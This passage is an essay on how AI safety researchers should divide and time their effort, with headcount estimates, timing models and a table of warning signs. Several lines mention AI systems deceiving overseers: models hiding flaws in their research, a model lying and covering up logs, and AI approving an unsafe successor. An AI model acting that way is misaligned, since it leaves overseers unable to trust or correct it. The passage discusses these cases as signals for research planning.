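| Tests for scheming | 30–60 | Pessimistic |
| Emergent misalignment, in which narrow bad training makes a model misbehave broadly | 10–50 | Pessimistic |
| AI control | 5–50 | Worst case |
| Training strong models with weaker supervisors | 2–20 | Average |
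| Supervising AI systems that improve other AI systems | 1–10 | Pessimistic |
| Scientist AI | 1–10 | Pessimistic |
| Natural abstractions, a theory of how different minds form concepts | 1–10 | Worst case |

These figures are very approximate. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and used only public information. One commenter found that all three titles listed for one organisation seemed to be invented. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology* notes that the same people can appear under several agendas, so the ranges don't add up to a total for the field.

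*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety. It evidently excludes many of the company staff whom Arb Research counts under ordinary training. It lists about 120 people at interpretability organisations, 100 at organisations that evaluate models, and eight in active groups working on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems. But it puts each organisation in one category, so all 40 people it counts at Anthropic are listed under interpretability. One commenter infers from past revisions that the analysis may undercount the field by 50–100%.

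Both sources suggest that few people work on theory. The shallow review gives headcount estimates for eight theory agendas, and the upper ends of those estimates add up to only 73 people, even if nobody is counted twice. Agendas are also spread unevenly across problems. According to *Orthodox Problems* (2025), 24 agendas could help with the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six could help with AI systems' tendency to resist correction.

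Published work on having AI systems align other AI systems looks almost as small. The four such agendas with estimates total at most 80 people. This probably understates handoff preparation, since companies do much of it without publishing. Nguyen and Barnett (2026), in *PSA*, point out that many people align current and next-generation models so that those models can help align later ones. They originally claimed in their title that almost nobody is working on alignment, but later narrowed the claim to direct work on aligning superintelligence. A reply to *PSA* estimates that a few hundred people work directly on alignment, but says that much more effort has gone into incremental improvements than into methods that could scale indefinitely. Much of the field therefore already depends on AI assistance succeeding, including many researchers who don't think of their work as preparing for a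 handoff.

This division matters to a researcher choosing between agendas. Suppose independent research has 70 theorists, interpretability has 150 people reverse engineering models, and the nth person in each adds 1/n as much as the first. Using the first-unit totals at the original probabilities, one more theorist would add about 1.5 times as much as one more interpretability researcher. This assumes that the newcomer is as good at theory as the existing theorists, and that 71 theorists are enough to get past any threshold.

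## When to move effort from one kind of work to another

The best division of effort in 2026 may be wrong by 2028, when people will know more about what research AI systems can do but have less time to act on it. People in the field therefore have to keep deciding what to do now, what to leave for later and when to change course.

### Reasons to start early and reasons to wait

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asks when work on a threat to humanity's survival does the most good. His main reason for waiting is "nearsightedness", meaning that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may learn that a different kind mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought specific research done in 2014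 might easily have less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

Other work benefits from an early start. Researchers waste less effort if they learn early that their field is heading in the wrong direction. People who learn a skill or gain influence early can use it for longer. Recruits bring in more recruits, so Ord thought an hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to be done in stages, each finished before the next can begin. Ord was least certain about this last reason, because the business examples he knew of suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

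In 2014, Ord concluded that people should first build general capacity and leave most direct research until later. But he was relying on surveys that put human-level AI around 2040 or 2050, and OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If a movement grows by 20% a year (an invented rate), one extra member becomes about 95 after 25 years, but only 1.7 after three. It is also easier to tell which research will be useful if today's models closely resemble the ones that will become dangerous. Both changes favour more direct research than Ord recommended. They don't rule out building capacity, since the danger could still be decades away, and his later essay *Broad timelines* recommends a portfolio that accounts for this uncertainty.

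Finding the right direction is urgent on any timeline. Ord accepts that some early research is worth doing because it shows what to work on next. Kirgis and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they gave agents open research questions. It is a good example because a clear result could change what hundreds of people do.

### Extra weight for dangers that might come soon

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives another reason to do direct research now. Many people will have a chance to work on a danger that is fifty years away, but only people working today can help with one that arrives soon. The early danger will therefore receive less work in total, so each unit of work on it counts for more.

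He compares AI that arrives within 20 years with AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now. He assumes that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, even to within a factor of ten, and that the chance of solving it therefore rises with the logarithm of the work done. The value of one more unit of work on the early scenario, divided by its value on the later one, is then

(p₁ ÷ p₂) × (n₁ ÷ n₂) × (r₂ ÷ r₁)

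where 1 stands for the early scenario and 2 for the later one. Here p is the scenario's probability, n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, and r is the total work people will do before they need a solution. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to guess the three ratios. Their median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. Work on the early scenario was therefore about three times as valuable, even though they thought that scenario much less likely.

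Cotton-Barratt's other model assumes that work attracts more work, so a field that is 1% larger today will still be 1% larger when the danger arrives. In this model, the later scenario loses its disadvantage, and work on it is about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early one. He designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expects the truth to lie between them. The guesses also varied widely. Those for the last ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30, which would put the first model's answer anywhere from about 0.5 to 10.

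The first model also applies to the current choice. Suppose there is a 25% chance that danger arrives in three years, before AI systems can help, and a 75% chance that it arrives ten years after that. On the earlier figures, people would do 3,000 researcher-years of work in the early case and 13,000 in the later case, when AI systems would add another 42,000. If today's work is equally relevant to both cases, one more researcher-year of direct research is worth about six times as much for the early case as for the later one. Without the AI labour, it would be worth only 1.4 times as much.

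This supports hedging against AI help that comes too late, but only if 3,000 researcher-years have a real chance of being enough. Someone confident that alignment needs at least 20,000 should reject the logarithmic assumption, because one more researcher-year would then achieve almost nothing in the early case.

### The discount for work AI may soon do cheaply

Suppose a result would take a person two years now, but AI systems could produce it in a week in 2028. It is worth doing now only if something depends on it before then, or if the AI labour might not come. Let q be the chance that AI systems will produce the result in time. Let g be the gain from the result if they won't, and e the gain from having it early if they will. The value of doing the work now is

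V = (1 − q)g + qe

If g is 1 percentage point, e is 0.1 and q is 80%, V is 0.28 points. A researcher would do better to spend the two years on a project that AI systems can't do and that is worth 0.4 points. If q is below about 67%, the first project is the better choice.

*Which questions can't we punt* applies similar reasoning to research on AI strategy. It recommends postponing questions that people won't need to answer until they have 100 times as much research capacity. It guesses that reaching that capacity will take about five years, but it could take anywhere from 1.5 to 15. By default, it would postpone work on aligning superintelligence. It would continue work on making early systems trustworthy. It would also continue work on better concepts for thinking about alignment, because AI systems may learn to do research with existing concepts before they can invent good new ones.

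A commenter agrees that the discount matters but doubts that it should rule out whole topics. If there is a 50% chance that AI systems will do vastly more work on a question before the answer is needed, human work on it loses about half its value, and at 90% it loses about nine tenths. But one project is often more than twice as good as another, so a researcher may still be right to choose the discounted one. If returns are logarithmic, the field as a whole should halve its work on a topic with a 50% chance rather than drop it.

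The commenter finds it hard to be more than 90% sure of AI help on most questions, because outsiders might not have access to the systems, people might need the answer early to persuade others, or AI might become good at engineering long before it is good at philosophy. Someone replying accepts the arithmetic but considers 90% a safe bet for some questions, and adds that people should ask how much they can achieve in the worlds without AI help, instead of only applying a discount. The worked example already does this by giving a separate gain for each world, so discounting independent research again for AI labour would count the same thing twice.

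The discount also has to apply to everyone's work, including alignment research. People sometimes argue against working on other problems because aligned AI could solve them later. *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* points out that the same argument lowers the value of doing alignment research now, because companies plan to hand that research to AI as well.

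Even when a question can wait, a little early work may be worthwhile. *Which questions can't we punt* recommends a low-effort first answer in case the judgement that it can wait is wrong. Another commenter adds that people who have done some of the work will find it easier to automate well, just as it is easier to hire someone for a job you know how to do.

### What can't wait

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask which problems people can leave to an aligned superintelligence. They write mostly about problems other than alignment, but much of their reasoning applies to problems that people might leave to trustworthy AI systems that do research. For example, if AI will soon speed up drug discovery enormously, searching for drugs by hand now helps only until that happens. They argue for preparing early for problems that will arrive before AI can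 help and for those where the chance to act will disappear.

Deciding whether to trust the first AI systems that do research is a problem of the first sort, because people have to settle it before they can rely on those systems. Human researchers' chance to use their influence, by contrast, will disappear. They can threaten not to work for companies that cross certain lines, but that threat will be much weaker once AI can do their jobs. Agreements to share power also become harder to reach once the winner is known. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the future's resources to a 20% chance of getting everything, but whichever country won would no longer have a reason to share. AI companies may also be more willing to promise each other access to safety methods while none of them has a clear lead.

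Some urgent work makes it easier to hand research over to AI systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest collecting specialised data, writing well-defined questions and building software that helps AI systems use their abilities. Getting AI help even a few months sooner could be very useful if it then arrives before the problem it is meant to solve.

People who follow Cotra's advice to specialise in what AI will find hardest have to predict what that will be. She told 80,000 Hours that she expects AI to do best at tasks where success is quickly visible, such as writing code that either runs or doesn't, and worse at carrying out a year-long plan. Her list of preparations includes social consensus as well as physical infrastructure. It could take years for the idea of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI and spend computing power on safety to become familiar enough for people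 to work out the details. She also wants governments to remove the red tape that keeps their staff from using AI, so that regulators can keep up with the companies they regulate. Safety organisations should probably have a team watching for when AI becomes useful to them.

Deep theory may need an early start too. Cotra points out that if a solution takes several insights, each building on the last, a hundred AI systems working in parallel still have to find them in order. Suppose a problem needs five insights and AI systems take a month to find each one. If people find the first two beforehand, the AI systems need three months instead of five, which could let them finish during a four-month takeoff.

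The AI systems must also be told to continue the work, or choose to. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* warns that these systems are unlikely to pursue an agenda that a company's leaders don't respect. It concludes that researchers should put much of their effort into making their agendas credible and explaining how the agendas would help. A theorist might therefore do more good by spending a month persuading a company's safety team that her problem matters than by spending it on the problem itself.

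### Signs that should move effort

A sign is useful if it is much more likely in one kind of world than in another. In the worked example, seeing a sign that would appear in 30% of success worlds and 75% of failure worlds lowers the probability of a success world from 40% to about 21%, which is the break-even point between handoff preparation and independent research. If the nth unit of effort on each kind of work adds 1/n as much value as the first, the field should then reduce handoff preparation from 63% of its effort to about 50%, so even fairly strong evidence shifts only about an eighth of the field's total effort.

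The sign also has to come early enough. The table gives rough judgements about both.

| Observation | Where to move effort | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Agents repeatedly write papers on open alignment questions that experts would accept | Handoff preparation | Early |
| Models judge research proposals as well as experts do | Handoff preparation | Early |
| AI speeds up capabilities teams far more than safety teams | Hedges against late help | Early, if companies measure it |
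| Models inside a company hide flaws in their research | Checkable proofs and human conceptual research | Early, if companies report it |
| A company misses its target for safety's share of AI labour | Cheap safety methods and outside checks | Early, if targets are quarterly |
| A new kind of AI matches language models on a few chips | Theory that doesn't depend on today's designs | Probably late |
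| A company's rate of discovery jumps | Precautions that take days or weeks | Late |
| AI systems approve an unsafe successor after a handoff | Bringing people back in, if they still can | Probably too late |

The table omits further success on public benchmarks and a delay to OpenAI's 2028 target because neither would be much evidence about which kind of world is coming.

The late signs would be convincing but leave little time. Suppose a company's discoveries speed up 12 months before danger arrives. If outsiders take three months to notice and researchers need six to learn a new kind of work, only three months remain to do it. A new kind of AI might give even less warning if Byrnes is right about how quickly it could become superintelligent.

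People could get more from the early signs by collecting them deliberately. Cotra wants companies to report their most worrying incidents, such as a model lying about something important and covering up the logs. She is also enthusiastic about a Forecasting Research Institute panel that asks AI experts, economists and skilled forecasters for detailed predictions over the next six months, year and five years. Alignment researchers who disagree about the handoff could similarly record what each expects agents to manage by a certain date. Africa would watch for sudden jumps in AI's ability to reason or to verify results, because these could make it possible to automate stating safety claims formally.

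It also helps to agree beforehand on what would count as a reason to act, because if AI improves in small steps, no single step may seem alarming. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a trigger point, such as AI doing 50% of the labour of machine-learning researchers. The trigger would need to be defined carefully, since one based on the share of Anthropic's code written by AI would already have been met. One based on all research labour might be harder to measure, but it would be a better indicator of how close the handoff is.

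### The cost of switching

Changing fields takes time, and research skills can take years to build. Suppose a researcher would be 30% more useful in another kind of work but would spend a year learning it. With T years left, switching is better only if

1.3(T − 1) > T

which requires more than 4.3 years. If she would be twice as useful, two years is the break-even point. So as time runs out, researchers need larger differences in value to justify a move. The roadmap's preparation phase, when people still lead the research, is a much better time to switch than the pause before a handoff.

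This favours starting hedges before they look necessary. Suppose each experienced theorist can train two newcomers a year, who can then train others. After two years, a field that started with ten theorists would have 90, and one that started with two would have 18. A field with no theorists left would have to start again from books and papers. So a small group working on an unlikely future has value beyond its results, because it can grow if that future starts to look likely. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise want at least some people to develop expertise even in problems that can mostly wait.

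Switching from conceptual research to experimental work may also be easier than the reverse. If agents stay better at engineering than at research judgement, a theorist who switches could use them to run experiments, but an engineer who switches couldn't rely on them for the judgement that conceptual research needs. That is a reason to train people in conceptual research early, even if most of them later help with the handoff.

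Starting too many hedges is risky because people who have spent years on an agenda may be reluctant to leave it. Ord's answer is to build resources that suit many purposes, such as money and influence. For a researcher, the closest equivalent might be a skill used in several kinds of work, such as designing experiments that distinguish between competing explanations. Funders could also agree on review dates with grantees and decide beforehand which results would lead them to move the money.

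Reputation can push people the other way. Cotton-Barratt notes that if a scenario has a 1% chance of happening, then in most of the 99% of cases where it doesn't happen, people will later think its chance was close to zero. Few researchers want to spend twenty years on something that will probably look like a waste. If funders judge hedges by whether the feared future arrived, researchers will tend to abandon that work too soon. It would be fairer to judge hedges by the evidence people had when they chose the work.
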